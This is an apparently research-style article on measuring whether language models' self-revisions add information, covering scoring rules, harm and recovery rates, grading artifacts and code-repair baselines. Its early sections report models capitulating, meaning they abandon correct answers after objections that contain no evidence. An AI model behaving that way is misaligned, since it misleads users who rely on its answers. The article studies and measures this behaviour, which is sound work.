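# Measuring whether a model's revisions to its own answers add information

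## What it means for a revision to add information

A language model is a program that continues text, and a chat assistant built on one answers a question by extending the conversation piece by piece. It can answer the same question more than once. A user may ask again, a program may request a second draft, the model may reason for longer, or new information may be available a month later. When the revised answer differs from the first, the change alone doesn't show what caused it. Anyone who relies on the model needs to know the cause because it affects which answer to trust.

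A model asked "Is 8,633 a prime number?" might answer yes, then change its answer to no when the user writes "Are you sure?" The change may reflect information if the model tried some divisions on the second pass and found that 8,633 is 89 × 97. It may also be noise, because models usually pick their words partly at random, and one that is equally likely to say yes or no will contradict itself on half of all pairs of tries. Or it may be capitulation, meaning that the model gave up its answer because of an objection that contained no evidence against it, and would have given up a correct answer just as readily. The revised answer is correct, but that doesn't show that the revision added information, since noise or capitulation can also turn a wrong yes into a right no.

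Separating the explanations takes many questions and some control over what the user writes. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, 200 trivia questions, kept its initial answers fixed (119 right, 81 wrong) and varied only the next message. A request to answer again corrected none of the wrong answers and made 5 of the right ones wrong. An objection that named no alternative corrected 12 and made 71 wrong. An objection that named the correct answer corrected 65 and made 15 wrong, while a plain statement of a wrong answer corrected 1 and made 77 wrong. Tran interprets the effect of the objection without an alternative as added randomness, because the answers changed without shifting toward any particular answer. That effect also fits the definition of capitulation, so the two explanations can both be true, since the model may abandon its answer under pressure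 and then pick a replacement at random.

The repairs that followed a correct hint are weaker evidence of good judgement than they look, since the model accepted wrong hints almost as readily. A hint can also sway a model without being attributed to anyone. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*, Hu and Qu (2026) tested six open models on seven sets of questions and measured how many right answers became wrong after each kind of second message. A plain request to double-check changed 10.3% of right answers to wrong ones. The figure was 66.5% for repeated lines asserting a wrong answer with no speaker attached, and 79.4% when the same assertion came from a panel of experts. Much of what looks like deference to other people is therefore a response to asserted text.

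Models differ a good deal in how well they revise their answers. Saadat and Nemzer (*Certainty robustness*, 2026) asked "Are you sure?" after each of 200 reasoning and mathematics answers. GPT-5.2 went from 133 right answers to 67, and Gemini 3 Pro from 169 to 174. Both models have since had successors, but the contrast shows that the wording of a challenge does little by itself to determine whether revisions improve accuracy.

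Real messages also mix evidence with pressure, as when a manager who wants a certain conclusion includes a relevant fact in the request. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) uses four versions of each scenario, with the evidence, the pressure, both or neither, to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant.

Sometimes a model's answer appears to change between drafts when it has not. Most experiments use a program to extract the final answer from the model's text, and that program may fail on one draft and succeed on the next. In *The Calibration Floor*, Chen, Qu and Wang (2026) examined 29 combinations of model and task. In the 12 where the program could not read a meaningful share of answers, those failures affected measured accuracy more than real changes of answer did.

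### Four settings for a second answer

The word "revision" covers four situations, which differ in what is new to the model.

| Setting | New evidence | New computation | Social pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new turn: the user replies to the answer | Only if the reply contains some | Yes | Often |
| A new draft: the model sees its answer and an instruction to reconsider | None | Yes | Depends on the instruction |
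| Continued reasoning: the model works on before giving its final answer | None | Yes | None |
| A later date: the model answers again with fresh news | Yes | Yes | Usually none |

In intrinsic revision, the model gets no new evidence, tool output or hint about whether its initial answer was right. The usual cases are a new draft and continued reasoning. The boundary with social pressure is not sharp, because an instruction from a program can evidently pressure a model much as an impatient user does. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gave 11 models five different instructions to reconsider the same initial answers to yes/no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. The neutral wording lowered it least, and wordings that pushed harder for a switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones.

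Revising an answer at a later date also differs from the other settings, where the correct answer stays the same and two incompatible answers cannot both be right. A forecast of 30% in March and one of 60% in June can both be sound, because the evidence changed in between.

### Where an intrinsic revision could get its information

It is not obvious how a second draft can improve on the first when nothing has come in from the world. Claude Shannon's theory of information makes the difficulty exact. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces an ideal observer's uncertainty about Y. The data-processing inequality limits what any computation t can do to it:

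I(t(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

Let Y be the true answer, Q the question and W the model's weights, the numbers in which training stores whatever the model has learned. The model computes its initial answer A₀ from Q, W and some random draws, and its revised answer A₁ from the same ingredients together with A₀. The random draws have no connection to the truth, so the two answers together can hold no more than the question and the weights did:

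I(A₀, A₁; Y) ≤ I(Q, W; Y)

A model whose training ended before an election cannot find out who won by revising its answer. Neither can several copies of the model that read only each other's output. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) develops a bound for such closed systems. It argues that debate among copies rephrases one perspective and tends to preserve the accuracy of answers while degrading the reasoning behind them. The data-processing inequality alone supports the weaker claim that the debate brings in no new facts.

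The data processing inequality limits the information in a revised answer to what the question and the model's weights contain, but this may be far more than the first answer conveyed. A one-word "yes", for example, leaves out most of what the model could have drawn on, and a second draft can add some of it by using the question and weights again.

The cap has no effect for 8,633. The question already determines the factorisation, 89 × 97, so an ideal observer with unlimited computing power has no uncertainty to reduce. By Shannon's measure, the factorisation gives that observer no information, even though it is what the user needed.

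Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the ideal observer with a limited one. They specify a family V of prediction methods that the observer can actually carry out. The remaining uncertainty about Y given X, written H_V(Y | X), is the smallest average penalty that any method in V achieves, where the penalty is −log of the probability that the method gave to the true answer. Usable information is the drop in that penalty when the observer gets to see X:

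I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible method, this is Shannon's quantity. If V is smaller, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an intercepted encrypted message. The ciphertext and the decrypted text contain the same Shannon information about the enemy's plans, but a reader who cannot break the cipher can use only the decrypted text.

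The prime-number question works the same way. A reader who can do one multiplication but not two dozen trial divisions may assign yes and no equal probability, which gives a penalty of 1 bit (using base-2 logarithms). When the second draft adds "89 × 97", the reader can multiply the factors and be certain of the answer, so the penalty falls to 0. The second draft has supplied 1 bit of usable information without adding any new fact about the world.

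In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) make a related point about AlphaZero, a game-playing program that reached superhuman strength without learning from human games. Its training used only the rules and a learning algorithm, both short to write down, so classical theories of information seem to imply that it learned next to nothing. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the information in an object depends on the computing power of whoever examines it.

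The phrase "adds information" is therefore incomplete unless we specify the reader and what that reader already has. The statement "8,633 = 89 × 97" by itself gives 1 bit to the reader with a pencil and nothing to one with a factoring program. *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) takes the question as its starting point and measures how much more a chain of reasoning conveys about the correct answer. For a revision, the starting point must also include the initial answer and whatever a reader could already extract from it.

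### Better as delivered, or more informative as a pair

There are two ways to test whether a revision adds information. The first is to check whether the revised answer, as it stands, is more accurate than the initial one, which matters when a system passes on only its final output. The second is to check whether a reader can learn more from both answers together than from the initial answer alone.

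Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, drew the same distinction for a different problem, that of finding out which layers of a language model encode grammar. The usual method scored a layer and a simple baseline separately and subtracted. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only where the word itself leaves it open. On its own it scores worse than a list of words with their commonest part of speech, and the subtraction comes out negative, although the layer supplies just what the list lacks. Hewitt and colleagues therefore compared the baseline plus the layer with the baseline alone. Carried over to revisions, the quantity is

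H_V(Y | A₀) − H_V(Y | A₀, A₁)

which is the usable information in the revised answer beyond what the initial one offered.

Revisions can add information even when they lower accuracy. In Zhang's data, Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes/no questions and then reconsidered. It changed 159 of its 2,921 initially right answers to wrong ones (a harm rate of 5.4%) and corrected 122 of its 349 initially wrong answers (a recovery rate of 35.0%). Using every revised answer would therefore have lowered accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. But the initial answer was right in 92% of the cases where the model kept it and in only 57% of those where it switched, so a reader who sees both answers can tell which questions to check by hand.

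Revisions that make a model's answers more accurate always add information, because a reader who would have used the initial answer can use the revised one instead.

Bayes' rule says how far a change should shift a reader's trust. It multiplies the prior probability by how likely the observation is if the hypothesis is true, and divides by how likely the observation is overall. Liu, Akalin and colleagues (2025), in *TRUTH DECAY*, challenged an older model, Claude Haiku, over several turns. It changed about 10% of its initially right answers and up to 50% of its initially wrong ones. Suppose 70% of initial answers are right. The probability that an answer was right, given that the model changed it, is then

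0.7 × 0.1 / (0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.5) ≈ 0.32

If the model changes its answer, the reader's trust in the initial answer should drop from 70% to 32%, even though the model's accuracy fell over those conversations.

A revision can pass the information test even if the change is only noise. A model tends to vary its answers when it is unsure, so a change is a sign that the initial answer may be wrong, even if the second pass did no useful work. But if right and wrong answers change equally often, a change provides no evidence about whether the initial answer was right.

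### Scoring beliefs stated as probabilities

"Belief" here means an answer or probability that the model expresses, with no claim about an inner state. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's degree of belief as the probability it gives to assenting to a yes/no question, divided by the total probability it gives to assenting or dissenting. They call this revealed belief and note that the measure would fail for a model able to lie. They also doubt that Bayes' rule yet applies to models as a norm for changing their own beliefs, since it is unclear what counts as evidence for a system without perception, but a reader can still apply the rule to a model's answers.

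A practical reason for the modest definition is that common measures of confidence can disagree. Tran applied four of them to the same Qwen2.5-7B conversations. After a simple request to answer again, the model's stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, the likelihood of its answer text rose by 0.14, a reading from its internal activations rose by 0.15, and the probability it gave to its answer being true barely moved. A study that reports a change in "the model's belief" has to specify which of these it means.

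Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. In Tran's experiment, 119 of the 200 initial answers were right, an accuracy of 59.5%. Accuracy doesn't take confidence into account, but calibration does. A model is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. If half the numbers in a list are prime, a model that gives every number a 50% chance of being prime is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help distinguish the primes from the other numbers.

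Scoring rules reward calibration and informativeness together. The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if not, so lower is better. If a model first gives 0.7 to the false claim "8,633 is prime" and then revises to 0.2, its score improves from 0.49 to 0.04. Some forecasting studies add the squared gaps for yes and for no, which doubles these figures and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The log score is the penalty introduced earlier with usable information, −log of the probability given to what turned out true. The same revision lowers it from 1.74 bits to 0.32. Under both rules, a forecaster gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually holds. But the penalty for being certain of a falsehood is 1 under the Brier score and unlimited under the log score.

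These rules measure how much information Llama-3.1-70B's revisions gave a reader. A reader who sees only the initial answers can do no better than to give each an 89% chance of being right, for an average Brier score of 0.095. A reader who also sees the revised answers can give the initial answer a 92% chance where the model kept it and 57% where it switched, which lowers the score to 0.085. The log score falls from 0.49 to 0.44 bits, so the revised answers added only about 0.05 bits of information per question, even though they were worse than the initial answers.

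Growing certainty is a poor measure of whether a revision adds information. In a worked example from *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026), a model starts at 0.5 on the correct answer, and its next reasoning step moves it to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chance. The model becomes more certain either way, yet its average log penalty rises from 1 bit to 1.74. The example even satisfies the martingale property, the rule that a rational agent's expected future belief equals its present one, because 0.9 and 0.1 average to 0.5. The update slope, which measures how far outcomes confirm the changes in a forecast, is zero.

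## Counting the answers a revision repairs and breaks

When every answer is either right or wrong, four counts describe the full effect of a round of revision on accuracy: the answers that stayed right, stayed wrong, changed from wrong to right, and changed from right to wrong. The evaluator collects one initial answer per question, keeps it fixed, has the model revise every answer, including the right ones, and marks both versions by the same rule. Zhang did this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, on the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems.

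| | Right after revision | Wrong after revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 186 | 44 | 230 |
| Wrong at first | 381 | 708 | 1,089 |

The revision broke 44 of the 230 answers that were right at first, a harm rate of 19.1%. It repaired 381 of the 1,089 that were wrong, a recovery rate of 35.0%. Accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%.

An experiment that revises only wrong answers can't show whether revision would break correct ones. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, asked eight models to write new items for the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of trick questions whose intuitive answer is wrong. Three of the eight models judged all the items, and only the items that failed were retried. The share of valid items rose from 23% to 44%, but it could not have fallen, because valid items were never revised. Retrying with the same 23% chance of success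 would have raised the share to 41% without any reflection. When a retry failed, it had the same kind of fault as the original 85% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if faults occurred at random.

Both marks must also measure the same thing. Some systems use the second call only to judge the initial answer. There is then no second answer to mark, so the table counts the model's mistakes as a judge, as Reitich points out in *Correction and Corruption* (2026).

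### How much harm a revision can afford

Call the initial accuracy p, the recovery rate r and the harm rate h. A share 1 − p of the questions starts out wrong, and the revision repairs a fraction r of them. A share p starts out right, and the revision breaks a fraction h of them. So

accuracy change = (1 − p) × r − p × h

For Llama-3.1-8B this is 0.826 × 0.350 − 0.174 × 0.191, a gain of about 26 percentage points.

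The revision breaks even when h = r × (1 − p) / p. Take a model that gets 950 of 1,000 questions right and has a recovery rate of 40%. It repairs 20 of its 50 errors. Breaking 20 of the 950 right answers cancels the gain, so a harm rate above about 2.1% makes revision a loss. The limit tightens quickly as the initial answers improve:

| Initial accuracy | Break-even harm rate at 40% recovery | Break-even harm rate at 100% recovery |
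|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40% | 100% |
| 75% | 13.3% | 33.3% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 11.1% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 5.3% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 1.0% |

A model that breaks a smaller share of its right answers can therefore still gain less from revising. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, found that Llama3-8B broke 8.3% of its right answers on GSM8K, yet its accuracy rose from 71.0% to 78.1%. GPT-4 Turbo broke 3.2%, and its accuracy fell from 93.6% to 92.1%. The repair and break rates for Llama-3.1-8B in Zhang's table would lower the accuracy of any model that starts above about 65%.

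That last calculation assumes that the rates would stay the same for another model, and they may not, because a harm rate depends on the model, the prompt, the questions and the marking rule together. The rates can change even when the model and the questions stay the same. Reitich had a model revise 357 programs that already passed their tests, and it broke 28. When the prompt also included material written by another model, the revising model broke 100.

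Zhang's wider results cover 29 open models on three benchmarks, with 82 combinations of model and benchmark in all. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of them:

- 20 of 28 on BoolQ, which has yes/no questions about a passage;
- 10 of 28 on GSM8K;
- 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, where the model judges whether a set of correlations implies a causal claim.

The many losses on BoolQ fit the break-even rule, since most models started there with 80% to 90% of answers right.

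Devstral-2, a coding model, had one of the largest changes, falling from 91.4% to 30.5% on BoolQ. Random guessing would score about 50%, so either the model switched its answers systematically or the scoring program could not read them. Qwen3-Coder-30B had another large change, rising from 56.1% to 83.7% on Corr2Cause. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B both scored exactly 84.77% on that benchmark, before and after revision, as they would if both gave every question the same answer. A revision prompt that merely pushed Qwen3-Coder toward the most common answer could therefore produce most of its gain.

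### Wording and selective revision

Rewording the prompt can reduce harm or increase recovery, but it rarely does both. Zhang's five instructions for BoolQ ranged from a strong push to keep the answer to a strong push to change it, and all five lowered average accuracy. Yang and colleagues tried a similar contrast on Llama3-8B. Asking the question again gave an average harm rate of 9% and a recovery rate of 29% over three benchmarks. A prompt that encouraged confidence lowered these to 4% and 15%, and one that encouraged criticism raised them to 32% and 49%. On GSM8K, the rates imply an accuracy of about 76% with the confident prompt and 69% with the critical one, both below the 78% from asking again.

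An alternative is to revise only some answers. Zhang trained a gate, a small classifier that uses features of the initial answer, such as its confidence, length and format, to determine whether to request a revision. Training it requires questions with known answers, but it can then be used on questions whose answers are unknown.

A useful gate has to beat both never revising and always revising. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, accuracy was 17.4% without revision, 43.0% with always revising and 43.6% with the gate, so nearly all of the improvement came from the revisions. The gate made a real difference for Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, where always revising lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while the gate raised it to 86.0% by accepting 276 repairs and 106 breakages.

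In other cases, the gate blocked useful revisions. Qwen3-Coder-30B scored 56.1% on Corr2Cause with the gate, compared with 83.7% when it revised every answer. For each model and benchmark, Zhang also had a program choose whether to never revise, always revise or use the gate, but accuracy still ended below its initial level in 10 of the 82 cases. The successes are provisional because Zhang could not confirm for every result that the gate's test questions were separate from its training questions.

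A gate saves computation because it decides whether to revise before the model generates a second answer. A rule applied after both answers are generated saves no computation, but it can use any disagreement between them, which is often the best available sign of an error.

All these comparisons treat one repair as worth one breakage. That may be wrong if, say, someone has already checked the initial answer and acted on it. Zhang gives a formula for the value of a gate compared with keeping every initial answer:

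ΔU = P(revised and repaired) − λ × P(revised and broken) − η × average cost of revising

Here λ is the number of repairs needed to make up for one breakage, and η converts computation into the same units. Zhang's experiments cover only λ = 1 and η = 0, but the published counts are enough to try other values. With η = 0, revising all of Llama-3.1-8B's GSM8K answers, which gives 381 repairs and 44 breakages, is worthwhile as long as λ is below 381/44, or about 8.7. For Olmo-3.1-32B on BoolQ, with 96 repairs and 40 breakages, the limit is 2.4. The break-even harm rate is inversely proportional to λ, so the 2.1% in the earlier example becomes 0.4% when λ = 5.

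### Telling a net change from chance

Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small model trained to reason at length, got 1,220 GSM8K questions right before revision and 1,216 after. It had made 27 repairs and 31 breakages. McNemar's test checks whether such a difference could be luck. It leaves out the 1,261 questions whose marks stayed the same, since they don't favour either version. If revision has no effect on accuracy, each of the remaining 58 is as likely to be a repair as a breakage, like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

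(repairs − breakages)² / (repairs + breakages) = (27 − 31)² / 58 ≈ 0.28

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and 0.28 is far below 3.84. By an exact calculation, 58 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 27 to 31 about 69% of the time. With 58 changes, the split would have to be about 21 to 37 for luck to be an unlikely explanation. Llama-3.1-70B's 122 repairs and 159 breakages on BoolQ meet that standard, since chance produces a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. The test concerns only accuracy, so changes that fail it can still help a reader decide which answers to check.

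Harm and recovery rates are often less certain than the net change, because each is calculated from only part of the data. Llama-3.1-8B had only 230 right answers that revision could break, and Zhang's 95% interval for its harm rate runs from 14% to 24%. A strong model's recovery rate is even less certain, because the model makes few errors. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its errors on hard maths problems while DeepSeek, a stronger model, repaired only 16.7%, and proposes that strong models make "deeper" errors. But DeepSeek got 94% of 500 problems right, so it made only about 30 errors and repaired about 5 of them. The proposal is plausible, but this comparison is weak evidence for it.

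### Faults in the record

A grading program that cannot find the final answer in a model's response usually marks the response wrong. If the model then restates the same correct answer in the expected format, the revision counts as a repair. *The Calibration Floor* measured this effect by making models state an answer the program could read, using reasoning they had already written. This closed a median of 71% of the gap between the usual estimate of self-correction and an estimate based only on changes in content.

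Formatting can also cause a correct revision to be counted as a breakage. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Wan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested several ways of revising answers to the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. After revision against a checklist, the accuracy of OpenAI's o3-mini fell from 86.7% to 0%. A drop to zero suggests a problem with the format of the answers more than with the model's arithmetic.

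Default rules can make a revision look harmless. Zhang asked OLMo-3-7B to reply KEEP or CHANGE on GSM8K, and the program treated unclear replies as KEEP. The model had 533 right answers before and after, with no repairs and no breakages. It wrote KEEP in 869 replies, and the program supplied KEEP for another 432. A careful record therefore has separate columns for the model's own reply and the answer the program finally used.

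Length limits also matter. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had 1,024 tokens (pieces of words) for its reasoning, and it ran out of tokens on 650 initial answers and 546 revised ones. Some of its 27 repairs may have come from a second chance to finish its reasoning.

Studies also differ in how they treat missing answers. Zhang marked them wrong, while *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) dropped any question on which a model timed out or refused. Dropping these questions can make revision look better than it is if the revision pass fails to give an answer mostly on hard questions. Reporting how many answers are missing from each pass lets readers judge how much this could matter.

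### Correct answers that leaked into the procedure

Much of the early optimism about intrinsic revision came from *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), in which a model wrote an answer, criticised it and rewrote it for up to four rounds, with no extra training. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. The gains were large in tasks such as dialogue, where people or GPT-4 chose the better text, but at most 0.2 points in maths. ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the maths answers was that everything looked good. The maths gains exceeded 5 points when an outside source identified the wrong answers.

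*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) showed how much outside help had contributed to other results. Some earlier studies had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Under that rule, right answers are never revised, so the harm rate must be zero. GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with this rule. Without the correct answers, it fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round of revision.

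Even the 89.7% is only 1.8 points higher than random revisions would achieve. Each question has five options, and the model had up to two rounds of revision. Two random guesses among the options it had not yet tried would repair half of its errors on average, for an accuracy of 87.9%.

Huang and colleagues published mostly total scores, and Reitich later worked out how many repairs and breakages were consistent with them. On GSM8K, GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of revision without labels. Nine answers were wrong at first, so it made between 0 and 9 repairs and between 8 and 17 breakages. Its recovery rate, the share of wrong answers it repaired, could therefore have been anything from 0 to 100%. When the correct answers were used to restrict revision to wrong answers, GPT-4 reached 195, so it made exactly four repairs.

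Weak initial prompts inflated other gains from revision. One Self-Refine task was to write text that included up to 30 given concepts, and revision raised ChatGPT's score from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues moved the fuller instructions from the feedback prompt to the initial prompt, the first draft scored 81.8% and revision lowered the score to 75.1%.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed the field in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and found no fair demonstration that prompting alone lets a model correct itself on general tasks. They considered a test fair only if it started from the best initial answer the model could give with the information available to the revision. They made an exception for tasks that are easy to check, such as listing politicians born in New York, where the model can verify one name at a time. Showing that revision is the best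 method also requires comparing it with fresh attempts that use the same amount of compute.

Zhang's GSM8K results probably fail Kamoi and colleagues' test of a fair start. Yang and colleagues measured Qwen2.5-72B at 95.7% on GSM8K without revision, but only 40.9% of Zhang's initial answers from the same model were right. One likely cause is a tight length limit, since Zhang's OLMo-3-7B run stopped at 256 tokens, which may be too few to finish the working. Much of Llama-3.1-8B's 26-point gain may therefore be due to poor initial answers.

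Yang and colleagues helped to explain why the early studies disagreed. They split self-correction into "confidence", the share of right answers that survive revision (one minus the harm rate), and "critique", the share of wrong answers that the model repairs (the recovery rate). The net result depends on both and on the initial accuracy, so two studies can both be correct even if a method raises scores in one and lowers them in the other.

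### Why results differ by task

Stav and colleagues looked for tasks where intrinsic revision works and found the clearest gains in Boolean satisfiability, or SAT. A SAT problem lists conditions on true/false variables and asks for values that meet all of them. Finding those values can be very hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6% to 65.0%, and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97% to 100%. None of the five models changed a correct answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of all questions.

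Part of that gain may come from the instructions. Stav and colleagues told the model to check the conditions one by one in the revision prompt, but only asked for values that satisfied the conditions in the initial prompt. They made sure the revision prompt contained no new facts about the problem, but the gain might have been smaller if the initial prompt had included the same instruction to check.

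They also compared 23 kinds of question in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a reasoning benchmark. Two language models rated how easy each kind was to verify and how much reasoning it needed. The average gain from revision correlated with both ratings (0.65 for ease of verification and 0.54 for reasoning). Logic-grid puzzles gained 16 points and film recommendations lost 4. This difference makes sense because a model can find contradictions when it rechecks a puzzle answer, but when it reconsiders a film recommendation it mostly finds another plausible film.

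Stav and colleagues report broken answers as a share of all questions, which can hide harm on hard tests. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 11.0% to 13.5% after revision, and 8.5% of all its answers went from right to wrong. Only 11.0% had been right at first, so the model broke 77% of its right answers (the harm rate) and repaired 12% of its wrong ones (the recovery rate). A model that ignored its initial answers and guessed again would produce nearly the same table.

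An easy check helps only if the model carries it out. Simple arithmetic is enough to verify a solution to the Game of 24, yet in Wan and colleagues' tests the Self-Refine procedure lowered the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from 84.7% to 52.0%, with a harm rate of 45%. The same procedure raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 17.3% to 33.7%. Both models did better when they restated the problem's variables and constraints before solving it again, with DeepSeek-R1 reaching 85.7% and GPT-4o 37.8%.

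A model can also detect an error without being able to correct it. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) reports that models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones on a set of objective multiple-choice questions, but only 0.9 to 1.6 times as often on a more subjective task, rating film reviews. On the objective questions, when correct labels guided the revision, Mistral Large and Llama-3.1-405B repaired only 17% of their errors and Claude 3.5 repaired 37%. Guessing at random among the remaining options would have repaired 33%.

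## Comparing a revision with a fresh attempt

A fresh attempt by the same model, which sees the question but not its earlier answer, is a harder baseline for a revision to beat than random guessing. Suppose a model solves a programming task in 30% of its attempts, and a set of tests rejects every wrong program. One retry raises the chance of success from 30% to 1 − 0.7² = 51%, even if the model uses no information from the failed attempt. A revision procedure that reaches 51% therefore does no better than a fresh attempt.

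Revising also takes more computation, since the model may write a critique and a new draft for every answer it reconsiders. The resampling baseline uses the same amount of computation on fresh attempts. If a test suite can check each attempt, the task counts as solved once any attempt passes. When nothing can check the attempts, the usual way to combine them is majority voting, which returns the most common answer.

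### A ladder of controls

A typical repair prompt for code bundles several things together. The model sees its failed program, learns that it failed, reads the test output and may write a diagnosis before trying again. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, added these one at a time:

| Retry condition | What the model sees | What the step measures |
|---|---|---|
| Blind resampling | The task only | The value of another draw, compared with no retry |
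| Placebo | The task, the failed program and a bare notice that it is wrong | The effect of seeing its own failed attempt |
| Feedback | The same, with the failing input, the expected output and the actual output | The value of the diagnostic content |
| Reflection | The same, with an instruction to diagnose the failure in prose first | The value of written reflection |

The placebo looks like feedback but contains no diagnosis, so any advantage of real feedback over it must come from the test output. A difference between the placebo and blind resampling is harder to attribute to one cause, because the placebo also lengthens the prompt and indicates that an earlier attempt failed.

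Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an open coding model, on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Each model first wrote one program per task, always choosing the most likely next token. If the program failed, the model had up to eight retries, in which it chose tokens with some randomness. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, with model sizes in billions of weights.

| Model | No retry | Blind resampling | Placebo | Feedback | Reflection |
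|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 56.6 | 74.9 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 |
| 3B | 59.8 | 77.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 74.3 |
| 7B | 70.9 | 82.0 | 80.2 | 81.0 | 82.8 |

At 1.5B, feedback gained 12.2 points over no retry, but blind resampling gained 18.3, so feedback was 6.1 points worse than trying again without it. In a paper with no resampling control, the 12.2-point gain would look like good evidence for self-repair.

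The test output had no measurable effect. Feedback scored 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points higher than the placebo at the three sizes, and chance could explain all of these differences. The largest difference was ten tasks, so a small benefit remains possible. Seeing the failed program lowered the score by 6.1 points at 1.5B and 6.9 at 3B, both more than chance would explain. The drop of about 2 points at 7B could be due to chance.

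At 7B, written reflection scored 0.8 points higher than blind resampling, a difference that could again be due to chance, and used 2.5 times as many output tokens. At 1.5B, it used 5.5 times as many and solved fewer tasks.

At 1.5B parameters, blind resampling repaired 42% of the failed programs and feedback repaired 28%. Programs that pass the tests leave the loop, so these figures measure only the recovery rate and can't show any harm to correct answers.

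### Anchoring on a failed attempt

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, in which a model that sees its failed program tends to edit it when it would do better to start over. When the prompt included the failed program, between 33% and 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% under blind resampling.

Near-copies of a failed program waste attempts. If a fresh program has a 10% chance of passing, eight fresh programs give a 57% chance that at least one passes. If four of the eight repeat a failure, the chance drops to 34%.

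To test whether longer prompts in general caused the harm, Verma put two solved programs for other tasks before the question and found no reliable change in accuracy. But this test used a single first attempt at every task, while the 6.1-point loss built up over as many as eight retries at the tasks the model had failed. A small effect of prompt length could go unnoticed on a first attempt and still matter over repeated retries.

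Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, ran a stronger version of the check on a larger model. They placed up to 32,000 tokens of unrelated code before programming questions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy stayed between 61% and 63%. But when the model wrote programs one after another and could see its earlier solutions, the programs resembled each other more than independent ones did (an average similarity of 0.96 against 0.88, where 1 means identical), and it reasoned for less time. In one chain of eight programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fifth, seventh and eighth were the same, although an error message followed each failure.

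Anchoring should do less harm when the first attempt is nearly right. Verma repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder, a model from another laboratory, and with an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model. Across all six configurations, the placebo's penalty shrank as initial accuracy rose, from 13.8 points for a DeepSeek model that solved 20% of tasks on the first attempt to 1.9 points for the Qwen model that solved 71%. The correlation was 0.96.

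Part of that trend, however, arises because only failed tasks get a retry, which limits the penalty for a model with few failures. Dividing each penalty by the share of failed tasks gives 14% to 18% for the four smallest configurations, 11% for DeepSeek at 6.7B and 7% for Qwen at 7B. The adjusted penalty still declines, but less steeply than the published one, and the decline depends on those two models.

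### Whether feedback has to fit the failure

In another placebo experiment, *Falsification, Not Exposure*, İşcan (2026) found that test output does carry useful information. The experiment used even smaller models (0.5B to 1.5B) and kept only the 290 cases in which eight earlier attempts had all failed. Each condition then had four more attempts. The models solved 8 cases when shown only the failed program and 11 when generic bullet points were added. When facts from the test run replaced the bullet points, they solved 26, the same number as with blind resampling.

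So the facts only offset the harm of seeing the failed program, leaving the model where it would have been without seeing it. İşcan's result for the facts is fragile, since the comparison with generic bullet points changed direction in a small separate sample. Verma and İşcan disagree about whether the content of feedback helps, but neither found that feedback beats a fresh attempt.

Feedback beat fresh attempts in a study of simulated robots. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (Aphale and Singh, 2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B wrote programs that made a robot arm lift and stack cubes. When a program failed, the model received short instructions from a lookup table based on the type of failure, such as a rule to grasp the object before lifting it, and wrote a new program without seeing the old one. Within five retries it recovered from 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3%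 when it resampled without feedback. The advantage held when both methods had the same number of tokens.

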